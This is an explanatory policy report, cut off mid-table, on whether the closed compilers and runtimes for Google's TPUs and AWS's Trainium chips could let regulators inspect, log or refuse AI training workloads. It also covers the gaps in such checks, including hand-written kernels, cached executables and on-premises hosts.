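# Vendor-Controlled Compilers as a Control Point for AI Chip Workloads

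## What is a vendor-controlled compiler, and why might it matter for governing AI chips?

A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a particular chip can carry out. Programmers can choose among several compilers for ordinary processors because manufacturers publish each chip's instruction set (the commands it can carry out and how to encode them), and anyone may write a compiler for it. Google and Amazon, by contrast, supply the compilers for their own AI accelerators, the TPU and Trainium, which are chips built for the large matrix calculations of AI, and they keep much of each compiler closed. A vendor-controlled compiler is one whose maker also makes the chip and decides how the compiler translates code, when it changes and who may inspect it.

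If every program for an AI chip has to go through one company's compiler, the company could perhaps use that compiler as a checkpoint for AI workloads. Whether that would work depends on what happens to a program between when it is written and when it runs on the chip.

### From source code to chip

Computing the matrix product C = A × B, where A and B each have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, takes about 137 billion floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit in which developers and regulators count training compute). Each of the 16.8 million entries of C needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of roughly 2 × 4,096³. Large neural networks spend most of their computation on products like this one.

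The programmer writes source code, which here is the single line of Python `C = A @ B`. That line uses a framework, a library of ready-made operations for building neural networks. The two best known are PyTorch, which began at Meta, and JAX, from Google. When the target is a TPU, the framework usually records the operation and those around it as a compute graph instead of computing the product immediately. The graph represents the workload's operations and the flow of data between them.

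The compiler receives this graph in an intermediate representation (IR), the form a program takes between source code and machine code. The multiplication is still easy to recognise in the IR because it is one node, labelled as a matrix product, with two inputs of stated shape and number format. A reader who knew nothing about the chip could work out the 137 billion operations from that node.

Then the compiler produces machine code. For TPUs the compiler is XLA, and Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU* describes how XLA cuts a matrix multiplication into blocks that fit the chip's matrix unit, a grid of 128 by 128 arithmetic cells. Each matrix in the example divides evenly into 1,024 blocks. If a matrix had 4,100 rows, the compiler would have to pad it with zeros up to 4,224. The output is an executable, a compiled file that holds machine code for the accelerator. GPU programmers more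 often speak of kernels, small programs that each run one operation, such as this multiplication, on the chip. In both cases the single labelled node has become a long sequence of loads, multiplications and stores, and recovering "a product of two 4,096-wide matrices" from that sequence takes some reverse engineering.

The last steps happen on the host, the ordinary computer the accelerator is attached to. Its runtime and driver load the executable onto the accelerator, set aside memory for A, B and C, and start the calculation.

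XLA compiles the graph when the first batch of data arrives, and later batches should have the same shape because, according to Google Cloud, recompiling each time would be too slow. So the compiler may process the multiplication once while the chip performs it millions of times.

### Why anyone wants to know what a chip computes

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 73 trillion multiplications of the size above. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of verifying them.

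Developers can misreport their use of chips in simple ways. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a developer with its own data centre that claims to spend 80% of its compute on inference (running finished models) and 20% on training, when the whole facility is working on one large training run. Similarly, export controls have to focus on who gets the chips because enforcement agencies cannot see what the chips are doing after delivery, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

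This is why there is interest in verifiable computing, the term *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses for letting a developer make claims about its use of chips that an outsider can check. Most proposals for achieving this involve new hardware, which is slow to develop and deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in governance hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips at the frontier of AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Compilers are already in use, which is a large part of their appeal and would be a good reason to use one for verification if it proved capable.

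### What secure boot leaves out

AI chips already check some of the software that runs on them. Under secure boot, a device accepts only firmware (the low-level code that operates the device) signed by the manufacturer. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) reports that only verified firmware and software can initialise NVIDIA's H100 GPU. An outsider can then confirm the result through attestation, in which the hardware provides a signed report of the software it has loaded. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), NVIDIA's report contains measurements and data identifying the firmware and driver versions, and the verifier compares each measurement with a list of allowed values that it fetches from NVIDIA.

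Other designs follow the same pattern. Caliptra is an open-source security block for data-centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded it, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025), the consortium behind it. The consortium's specification requires a chip to measure "the code and configuration it boots". For Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch.

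The code for the 4,096-wide multiplication, like everything else the user runs, reaches the chip after boot and launch, perhaps days later. So it seems that a GPU training a frontier model could return the same attestation as one simulating the weather, provided both run the same firmware and driver. A regulator could use the attestation to confirm that the machine is genuine and in a known state, but not to learn anything about the training run.

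The record can extend past start-up. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme from the company EQTY Lab in which hardware keys sign a record of the software initially loaded, and another key signs any code or data that arrives later. An auditor who also receives full logs can then check what ran. But someone still has to interpret the code in those logs, which is much easier if the code is in a form that shows what it computes.

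The compiler is one of the few places where every user program might pass while its operations still have names and sizes. Source code is readable, but it sits on the user's machines and can be written in any style. The driver handles every program, but only after it has become machine code. Sensors outside the chip pick up only traces of the work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, for instance, proposes putting taps on the network cables.

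### Inspecting, logging and refusing

A company in control of that point could do three different things with it, and they serve different ends.

A vendor-controlled compiler could inspect a program by reading its computation graph and deriving facts such as the number of operations per pass or the size of the largest matrices. This would help with reporting, because developers could base the figures they declare on facts derived automatically from the program itself. Calculating total operations would still require a separate count of runs, since the compiler may process a graph once for millions of executions.

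The compiler could log what it compiled, when and for whom, for later audit. Instead of the program itself, the log could hold a hash, a short fingerprint that shows only whether a file matches a stated value. The developer could then keep the program private and produce it if an auditor asked. Petrie and Aarne compare such local logs to an aircraft's black box, which investigators open only after an accident. As a compromise, they suggest that regulators might receive logs after a set delay, once the developer's secrets are out of date.

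The compiler could also refuse to produce an executable for a graph that breaks a rule. This is the only option that prevents violations, but it is also the one where mistakes do the most harm, because a false alarm during inspection only requires someone to explain, while a false refusal stops legitimate work.

Cloud companies offer a rough precedent. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers them as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers, and rates account-level enforcement as highly feasible because providers control their own hardware. Suspending an account blocks everything the customer runs, whereas a compiler could reject a single program.

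### Four tests

How much any of this is worth on a given chip comes down to four questions.

1. *Must every program pass through the compiler?* A regulator will often want proof of a negative, for example that no training run above a threshold took place. Ansari notes that hardware designs would support such claims by accounting for the chip's compute as a whole. One unrecorded route onto the chip is enough to spoil that accounting.

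2. *Can the compiler read what matters?* The IR gives the size of the example multiplication. It does not say whether the matrices belong to a chatbot or to a model of protein structure. Some graphs also contain custom calls, nodes that point to separately written code, which the graph compiler does not analyse as ordinary operations.

3. *Does it run where the user cannot alter it?* Google Cloud places XLA in the software image of the host, the same machine that runs the rest of the user's program. Petrie and Aarne contrast firmware under secure boot with ordinary software, which "can be easily modified or replaced". A compiler that a user can patch will log whatever the user wants it to log.

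4. *Does the chip or loader reject code from elsewhere?* The loader is the part of the host software that places an executable on the accelerator. To tell approved code from any other it would need something like a code signature, cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. Without a check at this point, an executable that someone compiled before a rule took effect would go on running after it.

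A compiler only needs to be able to read the program to give useful reports to a developer who wants to cooperate. An auditor who suspects the developer also needs the log to be complete and out of the developer's reach. A refusal to compile can stop someone determined to get around it only if the answer to all four questions is yes.

### Needing the compiler and having to use it

Google states on its page that code for TPUs "must be compiled" by XLA. "Must" can mean two different things here, and much of the argument about compilers as a control point depends on which one applies.

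If a phone's maker never told anyone how to write apps for it, every app would have to come from the maker, because nobody else would know how to produce one. This is a practical requirement, which lasts only until an outsider works out the format or an employee leaks it. After that, the phone will run the outsider's app as readily as any other. An iPhone has an enforced requirement. Many people know how to write apps for it, but mechanisms on the chip prevent users from installing unauthorised ones, as CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) points out. An outsider who knows the format still needs approval or a way to break the check.

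The requirement to use a vendor's compiler can be practical or enforced. It is practical if no one else can produce working code for the chip, and enforced if the loader, firmware or chip rejects code that the approved compiler did not produce. In both cases, every program on the chip ordinarily comes from the vendor's compiler. The difference appears when someone with money and a motive tries to do without it. A closed compiler is not by itself evidence of enforcement, since a company can keep its source code secret and still build a chip that runs any valid machine code.

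### Has anyone proposed it?

None of the best-known proposals for governing AI chips seems to explicitly name a vendor's compiler as the control point. Ansari surveyed the literature on compute governance from 2022 to 2026 and consolidated its hardware-level proposals into 20 mechanisms, from billing records and power meters to off-switches inside the chip. The compiler is not among them. However, the literature is scattered across preprints, memos and forum posts, so such a proposal may well have gone unnoticed.

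Several proposals come close to using a vendor-controlled compiler as a control point. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) calls for a secure processor beside the accelerator. The processor would analyse compute graphs before they run, for example to find their maximum FLOP count, and executable instructions would pass through it before loading. A compiler could do this analysis, and the control over loading resembles the check needed to enforce a compiler requirement, but the memo assigns both to new hardware. Petrie and Aarne develop the idea in two ways. In one, developers declare their compute graph in advance and the system verifies that the chip executes it. In the other, the hardware is accessible only through a framework with a limited set of functions, so some forbidden workloads cannot be written. In *Verifying International Agreements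 on AI* (2025), developers declare whether a workload is training or inference when they load it, and system software on the cluster checks the declaration.

Other papers discuss licensing workloads. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) mentions, as future work, licences that would let a chip run only approved workloads. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question how to ensure that specific code runs only with a licence that the chip itself verifies.

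We can only guess why the compiler is missing. One plausible reason is trust. The flexHEG designs aim for open, auditable components that rival states could both accept, and a closed compiler from a single American company is close to the opposite. Another possible reason is Petrie and Aarne's argument that verification software can provide evidence about how someone used the hardware but cannot enforce anything, because developers remain free to run different software with no built-in guarantees. This argument assumes that developers have other software to run. If only the vendor can produce working code for a chip, they may have no alternative. Google's TPU is the obvious case for testing how far that is true.

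## How does a program reach a Google TPU, and who controls each step?

Programs for Google's TPU are written in open-source frameworks and then passed to libtpu, a library that Google distributes without its source code. Libtpu contains both the compiler that produces the chip's machine code and the runtime that loads it. Customers can read and change the frameworks, but they have to use libtpu as Google ships it.

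### One training step, from JAX to the chip

The product C = A × B can represent a very small neural network if A holds input data and B holds weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A training step computes C, compares it with the desired output, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Calculating the contributions takes a second product of the same size, so the step needs about 275 billion FLOP.

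JAX first traces the programmer's Python function by running it once on placeholders that have a shape and a number format but no values, and recording each operation. The record is a compute graph in StableHLO, the portable version of XLA's IR. All of this happens in open-source code, so a user can print the graph, rewrite it, or produce one without JAX. In *Automatic Full Compilation of Julia Programs and ML Models to Cloud TPUs*, Fischer and Saba (2018) used less than 1,000 lines of code to generate XLA's IR from Julia programs.

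The graph then passes through an interface called PJRT. According to Google's *PJRT simplifying ML hardware and framework integration* (2023), whoever provides the compiler and runtime for a chip packages them as a plugin, which the framework loads as a dynamic library. PJRT is open source, but the implementation behind it "can be opaque to the frameworks". For TPUs, the plugin is libtpu.

Inside libtpu, the graph becomes HLO, the form that XLA works on. As Fischer and Saba explain, an HLO operation has static operands, which configure it and need values at compile time, and dynamic operands, which are arrays whose contents can arrive later. In the matrix product, A and B are dynamic operands, while the rule for which dimensions to sum over is static. XLA can therefore compile the product without the values in A, as long as it has A's dimensions, 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns.

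XLA then rewrites the graph in a series of passes, without changing what it computes. Some passes remove redundant operations, and others merge neighbouring ones so that intermediate results stay out of main memory. XLA also plans memory use for the whole program at once.

The TPU backend then turns the rewritten graph into machine code, producing the executable. *Google TPUs Series*, a set of lecture slides, calls HLO "the architectural dividing line" between the portable part of the process and the part specific to the chip. In the chip-specific part, the backend schedules the matrix unit's work, data transfers between memories, and the instructions that start in each clock cycle.

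Finally, the runtime loads the executable onto the TPU. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, the host streams data into a queue, and the chip loads it from there. JAX keeps the executable and runs it again for the next batch.

| Step | Software | Source code | Who runs it when a customer rents a TPU today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python to StableHLO | JAX or PyTorch | Open | The customer |
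| Hand-over to the compiler | PJRT | Open interface | The customer |
| HLO passes | XLA, as built into libtpu | Mostly shared with open XLA | The customer, using Google's file |
| Scheduling and machine code | TPU backend in libtpu | Closed | The customer, using Google's file |
| Loading and starting | Runtime in libtpu | Closed | The customer, using Google's file |
| Execution | TPU and its firmware | Closed | Google |

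### Is the TPU compiler still closed?

In *Compiling Tensorflow/JAX with custom XLA optimisation passes on TPU*, Artemev (2022) asked XLA's developers how to add his own optimisations to the TPU compiler, as he had already done for CPUs and GPUs. Peter Hawkins, a Google engineer, replied that this was generally not possible. He called the compiler "a closed-source black box", although most of its front-end HLO passes were the same as those in open XLA. Users could rewrite the HLO before it entered the compiler, but could not change anything after that point.

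XLA's TPU backend still seems to be closed source. In 2024, a developer who wanted to use TPUs from Go asked how to build XLA for them. A reply in the GitHub thread *How to build for TPU* explained that the TPU backend was not open source and that access came through a prebuilt libtpu file. A package index hosted by CERN lists a 2026 release of libtpu as prebuilt Linux files of 130 MiB each.

Anyone can build XLA's CPU and GPU backends from the public code, but not its TPU backend. Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* still describes XLA as an open-source compiler for TPUs, CPUs and GPUs, most likely because it uses "XLA" to mean the shared project. Fischer and Saba called XLA "partially open source" in 2018.

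Anyone can read the open versions of the front-end passes, but an outsider cannot easily confirm that libtpu runs the same passes and no others. Google could add a pass that logs or rejects certain graphs without including it in the public repository.

Customers have some influence over the closed part through its settings, but Google can change which settings are available. MegaCpp's *libtpu and jax interaction*, an engineering blog post, reports that libtpu 0.0.36 accepted an option for disabling HLO passes and that a February 2026 build of version 0.0.37 rejected it as unknown. If Google had written a workload check as an ordinary pass in the older version, a customer might have been able to disable it with one line in a script.

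### Why nobody else compiles for the TPU

Anyone writing a rival compiler would first need to know the TPU's instruction set, and Google has never published a full manual for it. They would then have to schedule the chip's work in far more detail than most processors require.

An ordinary processor makes many decisions while a program runs, such as reordering instructions when one has to wait and keeping recently used data in nearby memory. On a TPU, the compiler handles much of this. According to *Google TPUs Series*, the chip uses very long instruction words, each holding commands for several units that start in the same clock cycle. The compiler has to choose these combinations in advance and schedule copies into on-chip memory so that each block of data arrives before the matrix unit needs it.

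Splitting A and B into 128-wide blocks turns their multiplication into 32,768 block products. A compiler that got the order or timing wrong would produce code that runs slowly or gives wrong answers.

Google can also change the instruction set between generations without keeping old machine code working, because its customers keep their programs in JAX or PyTorch and can recompile them for a new chip. The eighth generation comes in two designs, one for training models and one for serving them, and a rival compiler might need new work for each.

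All of this makes Google's compiler a practical requirement. PJRT is an open interface, so a rival who knew the chip well enough could write another plugin for it. Whether the chip would accept the resulting code depends partly on who controls the host.

### From Google's host to the customer's

When Google first rented out TPUs, customers had no direct access to the machines the TPUs were attached to. A customer rented an ordinary virtual machine, which communicated over the network with a TPU host that Google ran. At first, this setup ran only programs written in TensorFlow, Google's older framework. On 27 September 2018, Google added an interface called XRT. Fischer and Saba describe it as a web service that accepted serialised XLA IR, which is an HLO graph packed into a file. XRT also gave customers some control over memory on the remote machine.

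Under this design, Google's host had to receive a readable copy of every graph. It also received the requests to run each program and the data to run it on, so it could have counted executions as well as compilations. If Google had refused to compile a graph, the customer could not have modified the compiler to get around the refusal, because the customer had no copy of it. The XRT interface, as Fischer and Saba describe it, also seems to have offered no way to upload finished machine code. They mention no screening of graphs, and Google may never have considered any, but it had the access that screening would have required.

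Google changed the design by introducing TPU VMs, virtual machines that run on the TPU host itself. It announced them on 1 June 2021 in *New Cloud TPU VMs make training your ML models on TPUs easier* (Spiridonov, 2021), though some customers had been using them since the previous October. Customers got root access, which is full administrative control of the virtual machine, and a copy of libtpu.

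Spiridonov gave usability as the main reason. Programmers could now debug a model line by line on the machine next to the chip. Programs could also run faster because they no longer made round trips across the data centre's network, and customers could save money by preparing their data on the TPU host instead of renting extra machines. He quoted customers including Keno Fischer, who co-wrote the 2018 paper and was pleased to be rid of the network connection's limits. TechRadar's *Google Cloud wants to make it a lot easier* reports Google's claim that the new design also allowed some kinds of training that the old one could not support, such as distributed reinforcement learning.

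Google gave up a good position for oversight when it made this change, although it did not present the decision that way. The compiler now runs inside a system that the customer administers, so Google does not automatically receive the graph. With root access, the customer can alter the software around libtpu, keep using an old libtpu, or try to patch the libtpu file itself, although a 130 MiB binary without source code is hard to modify.

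Google still owns the physical host, runs the layer that creates the virtual machine, and supplies the chip's firmware. It also knows how many TPUs each account is using and for how long, and it can shut the account down. But Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family* describes a TPU instance as having "direct access to the underlying TPU hardware", so Google could not rely on the customer's copy of libtpu to guarantee that only output from Google's compiler reached the chip. It would need to add a check in the firmware or the chip, or move compilation back to its own machines.

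### Hand-written kernels

Programmers can make some of XLA's choices themselves by writing a kernel by hand in Pallas, an extension of JAX. They then decide how to split up the data and when to move it. They do this mostly for operations where XLA's code is too slow.

A Pallas kernel still passes through Google's software. Mosaic, the code generator for Pallas on TPUs, has its own IR. JAX places the kernel, represented in that IR, inside a custom call in the HLO graph. XLA's graph passes treat the call as opaque apart from its declared inputs and outputs. Elsewhere in libtpu, Mosaic compiles the kernel into machine code, which becomes part of the same executable.

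If someone replaced the multiplication of A and B with a Pallas kernel, the HLO graph would show two 4,096-wide matrices going in and one coming out. The kernel could be computing a matrix product, which takes 137 billion FLOP, or an addition, which takes 17 million. A check limited to ordinary HLO operations could not distinguish the two. Google could extend the check to Mosaic's IR, which libtpu has to read anyway, but recognising a matrix product there takes more work because the IR describes block-by-block steps.

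Google Cloud still lists neural networks with custom operations in the main training loop among the workloads that TPUs do not suit. This advice looks dated, because *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents custom kernels as a normal way to get the most out of the chip. It says that engineers can use them to write "low-level hardware instructions", and that the kernels feed into TorchTPU's lowering path, the series of translations from graph to machine code. The quoted phrase therefore seems to mean finer control within Google's system, rather than a way to bypass the compiler with machine code from outside.

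### What TorchTPU changes

For years the TPU worked best with JAX, which usually passes XLA a whole training step as a single graph. Most AI developers use PyTorch, which by default runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it (eager execution). PyTorch/XLA, an earlier bridge between PyTorch and the TPU, required every chip to run the same program, so even a little extra logging on one machine could cause trouble. TorchTPU, which Google described in April 2026, is meant to let PyTorch programs run on TPUs almost unchanged.

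TorchTPU offers three eager modes. Debug Eager sends one operation at a time and waits for it to finish, while Strict Eager sends single operations without waiting. Fused Eager merges operations into larger pieces as they arrive. Basile and colleagues say this makes it 50% to 100% faster than Strict Eager, and sometimes more. Programmers who want the best performance can still have TorchTPU translate the whole graph into StableHLO and pass it to XLA.

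All of these modes use Google's compiler, but they differ in how much of a workload they send it at once. In Strict Eager, the compiler would receive the training step above as a handful of separate operations. A check that examined each operation alone could not directly show that they belonged together or formed a training step. The modes also share a cache of compiled code, so a model with 100 identical layers may need only one compilation for each kind of operation. A log of compilations would then list a few common operations but not how the program combined them.

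Array shapes in the graph may also become less exact. In 2018, XLA needed the exact size of every array before it could compile a program. Basile and colleagues are working on "bounded dynamism", which would let one executable handle a range of sizes. Anyone reading the graph would then know only an upper limit for some dimensions. This would make a FLOP count less precise, but it matters little for a rule about very large models, since the limit still provides a ceiling.

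More programs can now reach the TPU, and on the evidence so far all of them do it through libtpu. Before October 2026, vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, had brought JAX and PyTorch models together under what the vLLM project calls "a single lowering path" to the TPU. That month, new versions of vLLM and SGLang, a similar program, began to support PyTorch natively on TPUs.

### Can customers save and reload compiled programs?

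PJRT's published header file lists the functions a plugin can offer, including one that saves an executable to a file and one that loads it again. Customers can also set up a cache that does this automatically. MegaCpp describes a setting that tells XLA where to store compiled code, and Basile and colleagues say that TorchTPU's cache can persist across several hosts. An executable can therefore run on a machine that did not compile it.

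Google is also building a library of kernels for standard operations, to shorten the wait the first time a program runs. Google would compile these kernels in advance, so the customer's copy of the compiler would never process them.

A saved executable has already gone through the compiler once, so caching can avoid rules introduced later but not those in force when the program was compiled. PJRT's header file requires that the same version of the library produced the saved file, but this is a compatibility requirement and does not prove where the file came from. A developer can meet it without Google's involvement by keeping the old libtpu along with the old executable.

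Google could close this gap with a loader that accepts only executables carrying a current Google signature. Google's introduction to Cloud TPU and its posts on PJRT and TorchTPU don't mention such a check. The driver or firmware may contain an undocumented one, but an outsider would have to try loading code that Google's compiler didn't produce to find out. The public evidence so far suggests that developers need Google's compiler in practice, but gives no reason to believe that a check enforces its use.

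### TPUs outside Google's data centres

Until 2026, Google's customers used TPUs in its cloud, on machines that Google owned. In April, Pichai (2026) announced in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that Google would start supplying TPUs to a few chosen customers for use in their own data centres. In July, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, confirmed that the first deliveries had taken place in the second quarter. Ghoshal (2026) notes in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that she did not name the customers. Google was still keeping most of its TPUs for its own use or for rent.

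By October, sales of TPU systems were contributing noticeably to Google Cloud's growth. Its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told investors that a system consists of "hardware, system software, compilers, the whole thing" (Haranas, 2026), so the compiler is part of what the customer buys. Kurian also said that Google was making TPUs available to other cloud providers. One of these, Oracle, plans to offer TPUs in its own cloud from 2027 and says it will provide the power, cooling and data-centre networking (Oracle, 2026). It does not say whether Oracle or Google will administer the hosts.

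It is less clear which AI developers have TPUs on their own premises. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs* reported that Meta had agreed to rent TPUs and that a purchase was being considered for the following year. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported that Meta was serving AI models on TPUs, and its headline places the chips in Meta's buildings.

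ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* reports that Anthropic has announced an agreement for several gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, most of it in the United States, but does not specify who will own or run the sites. Third parties may host some of Anthropic's TPUs. TechSpot's *Google is spending billions*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a data-centre cluster in New York State whose developers plan to rent thousands of Google's chips to Anthropic, with a $3.2 billion financial guarantee from Google.

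IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* cites a Morgan Stanley analyst's forecast that Google will sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027. Even a fraction of those sales would put a good deal of frontier-scale computing on hosts that Google does not own.

Whoever owns the host can replace its operating system, disconnect it from the internet and decide which updates to install. Google can no longer shut down a virtual machine there, and it has no automatic record of how many chips are running or for how long. Google could write reporting requirements into the sales contract or build a licence check into the software it delivers, but it has not said publicly whether it has done either.

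Google would still have some influence through updates. CERN's package index shows new versions of libtpu about every two weeks in the spring of 2025, and a customer who stops updating misses bug fixes, faster code and support for the next generation of chips. Missing these updates would fairly soon hurt a company that experiments with new kinds of models. But a company that wants to finish one large training run could keep using a version of libtpu that worked on the day the hardware arrived, and Google might never find out what it compiled.

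## How does a program reach an AWS Trainium chip, and how much of the compiler can users bypass?

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out Trainium chips with a set of software tools called Neuron. Neuron's main compiler starts from an HLO graph, as Google's does, and could inspect it in the same way. But AWS also lets customers write instructions for the chip themselves, and this code skips three of the compiler's four stages. Anthropic, which uses more than a million Trainium chips, writes such code.

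### The standard route

A programmer who writes `C = A @ B` in PyTorch or JAX rarely has to call the compiler. AWS's *What is the Neuron Graph Compiler (neuronx-cc)?* describes a plugin that calls it for them. The framework traces the model and writes the HLO graph to a file. The Neuron Graph Compiler (neuronx-cc) turns that file into an executable in AWS's own format, NEFF (Neuron Executable File Format). The Neuron Runtime then loads the NEFF onto the chip's cores and starts it.

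Customers can also run neuronx-cc by hand. Some of its options describe the workload. One marks the model as a transformer (the design behind most language models), and another turns on optimisations for training large language models across many machines. A regulator would find these labels useful, but the customer chooses them, and the default model type is "generic".

Compilation already fails if a graph contains an operation that neuronx-cc does not support. AWS's *How to generate a NEFF file* advises the customer to split up the model so that the compiler never receives that operation. AWS could presumably make compilation fail in much the same way for a graph that breaks a rule, and a customer could again respond by splitting up the model.

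AWS's *Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI)* divides the work of neuronx-cc into four stages:

1. *Graph optimisation.* The compiler simplifies the graph without considering any particular chip. It calculates constants in advance, merges neighbouring operations, and plans to recompute some intermediate results so that the chip doesn't have to store them. The product of A and B is still a single labelled node.
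2. *Loop optimisation.* The node becomes a set of nested loops over blocks of A and B. The compiler chooses the size of the blocks and how to lay them out in memory.
3. *Mapping to instructions.* The compiler replaces the body of each loop with instructions that the chip can carry out. In an example from AWS's *About Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI)*, one matrix instruction multiplies a 128 × 128 block by a 128 × 512 block. At that size, the 4,096-wide product takes 8,192 matrix instructions.
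4. *Hardware-specific scheduling.* The compiler assigns memory and puts the instructions in an order that keeps the different parts of the chip busy at the same time.

A workload check would be easiest to add at the graph stage. The total arithmetic is still fairly easy to calculate in the last stage, because each of the 8,192 instructions performs about 16.8 million FLOP, which adds up to the same 137 billion.

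In October 2026, AWS (2026) released a public beta of TorchNeuron, which connects PyTorch directly to Trainium and replaces an older bridge based on XLA. Like Google's TorchTPU, TorchNeuron can compile a whole model or run operations one at a time. Running operations one at a time would probably cause the same problem for a check as it would with TorchTPU.

### Writing instructions by hand

According to AWS, customers could once program its AI chips only by defining a high-level model in a framework. This may be slightly too strong, since AWS also has a separate library for custom operators on the chip's general-purpose processors, though it now directs users of that library to NKI. When customers had to use a framework, a check in the graph stage would have covered almost every program.

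The Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI) is a Python-based language for writing kernels that gives programmers control over individual instructions and over where data sits in the chip's memory. NKI has its own compiler, separate from neuronx-cc. AWS's *About the NKI Compiler* explains that this compiler runs the kernel's Python code once and records each chip instruction the code calls. The compiler then makes a few adjustments to memory use and scheduling, but otherwise keeps the programmer's choices.

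Meanwhile, the framework builds the graph for the rest of the model. Where the model uses the kernel, the graph contains a custom call that refers to the NKI Compiler's output. The back end of neuronx-cc, which carries out the fourth stage, follows the reference and generates machine code for the kernel and the ordinary operations together. AWS now adds kernels "very late in the compilation process," later than in earlier versions of NKI, to give programmers more predictable results.

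NKI kernels therefore skip graph optimisation, loop optimisation and the mapping to instructions. Programmers can also skip parts of the fourth stage, for example by assigning memory themselves.

### What a check on the graph would miss

If a developer moved the whole training step for A and B into one NKI kernel, the graph would show only a custom call's input and output arrays, as with a Pallas kernel on a TPU. A check that searched the graph for matrix products would find none, although the kernel performs two, and about 275 billion FLOP in total.

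Real kernels can hold far more than this. In April 2026, AWS added an experimental "megakernel" to its library of ready-made NKI kernels (AWS, 2026). It runs several transformer layers at once to generate text. The library also has training kernels, including some that calculate a model's error and others that update its weights. NKI kernels can exchange data between cores, so a workload does not have to return to the ordinary graph each time the cores communicate.

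The four Neuron releases between May and October 2026 added 74 kernels to the library, most of them experimental. In April, AWS also released open-source tools that let AI coding agents write and debug NKI kernels, starting from PyTorch code or a plain-English description. Few companies used to have engineers who could do this work. If the agents do it well, a graph check will miss more and more code from ordinary customers too.

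Some kernels would not hide what a program computes. The compiler often replaces common operations with AWS-written kernels, but the original operations are still in the graph before the replacement. A check could also use a list of AWS's published kernels and what each one computes. Kernels that customers write or modify would be harder to check.

A graph check might also miss programs run with nrtpy, a tool that loads and runs NEFF files from Python. The customer compiles these files from NKI kernels and runs them without PyTorch or JAX, so there may be no model graph to check. AWS suggests using nrtpy for benchmarks and test programs. To run a frontier model this way, a large developer would have to replace everything the framework normally does, which would be a lot of work but probably not impossible.

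All of this code still goes through AWS's tools. The NKI Compiler processes the kernel, the back end of neuronx-cc produces the machine code, and the Neuron Runtime loads it, even when the customer uses nrtpy. AWS could therefore put a check in the back end, where the kernels are combined with the rest of the model. The check would work on instructions instead of named operations, which is enough to count FLOP but makes it harder to tell what the program is for.

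The compiler's back end may not even be able to count a program's total FLOP. NKI offers loops whose number of repetitions can depend on data available only while the program is running. The back end could work out how many FLOP one repetition takes, but not whether the loop will run ten times or ten million.

### What a NEFF file contains

AWS's *Work with NEFF Files* describes a NEFF as a 1,024-byte header followed by a tar archive, which is an ordinary bundle of files. AWS supplies a tool for unpacking NEFFs.

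The archive is more readable than plain machine code. The instructions are in binary files, but other files list the program's variables, their sizes and many of the data transfers in plain text. If A held 16-bit numbers, for example, it could appear as an input of 33,554,432 bytes. Another file names the mathematical functions that the program needs. One group in AWS's example is called "gelu_and_others", after GELU, a function common in neural networks but not in weather simulations. An auditor with only the NEFF could therefore learn something about the workload, though much less than from the HLO graph.

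The header records the file's name and size, version numbers, and how many cores the program needs. It also has a 32-byte hash field and a 16-byte identifier. The documentation lists no field for a code signature.

The hash can reveal that a file was damaged on its way to the chip, but not who made it. Someone who changes an instruction in the archive can calculate a matching hash and write it into the header without a secret key or help from AWS. The identifier doesn't prove origin either, because whoever writes the file can fill it in. The hash would be more useful if AWS or a regulator kept a list of approved values, since an altered file's hash would not be on it.

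Trainium may still check where code comes from, even though the header has no signature field. AWS could store a signature inside the archive, in a separate file, or in the last 468 bytes of the header, which are padding and have ample room for a typical 64-byte signature. The runtime, driver or firmware could also contain an undocumented check. An AWS customer could test part of this by changing a harmless byte in a NEFF, updating the hash and trying to load the file. If it loaded, there would be no effective check on where that file came from.

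The runtime can reject programs on technical grounds. AWS has announced that a future version will reject compiled models containing a certain kind of data transfer, and that customers will have to recompile them. AWS could enforce a rule about workloads in the same way. But when AWS drops a feature, it often tells customers who still need it to stay on an older release of Neuron. Customers could also stay on an older release to avoid a new rule, at least for as long as the old software worked with the chips.

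### How much of Neuron is open source?

If a compiler's source code is public, customers could build their own copy without a workload check. AWS's statements about how much of Neuron is open source are inconsistent. The Neuron product page calls several parts "fully open-sourced", but AWS's *Neuron Open Source Repositories and Contribution*, as it stood in late November 2026, lists fewer.

| Part of Neuron | Does the product page call it open source? | Is it on the November 2026 list? |
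|---|---|---|
| TorchNeuron, the PyTorch extension | Yes | Yes |
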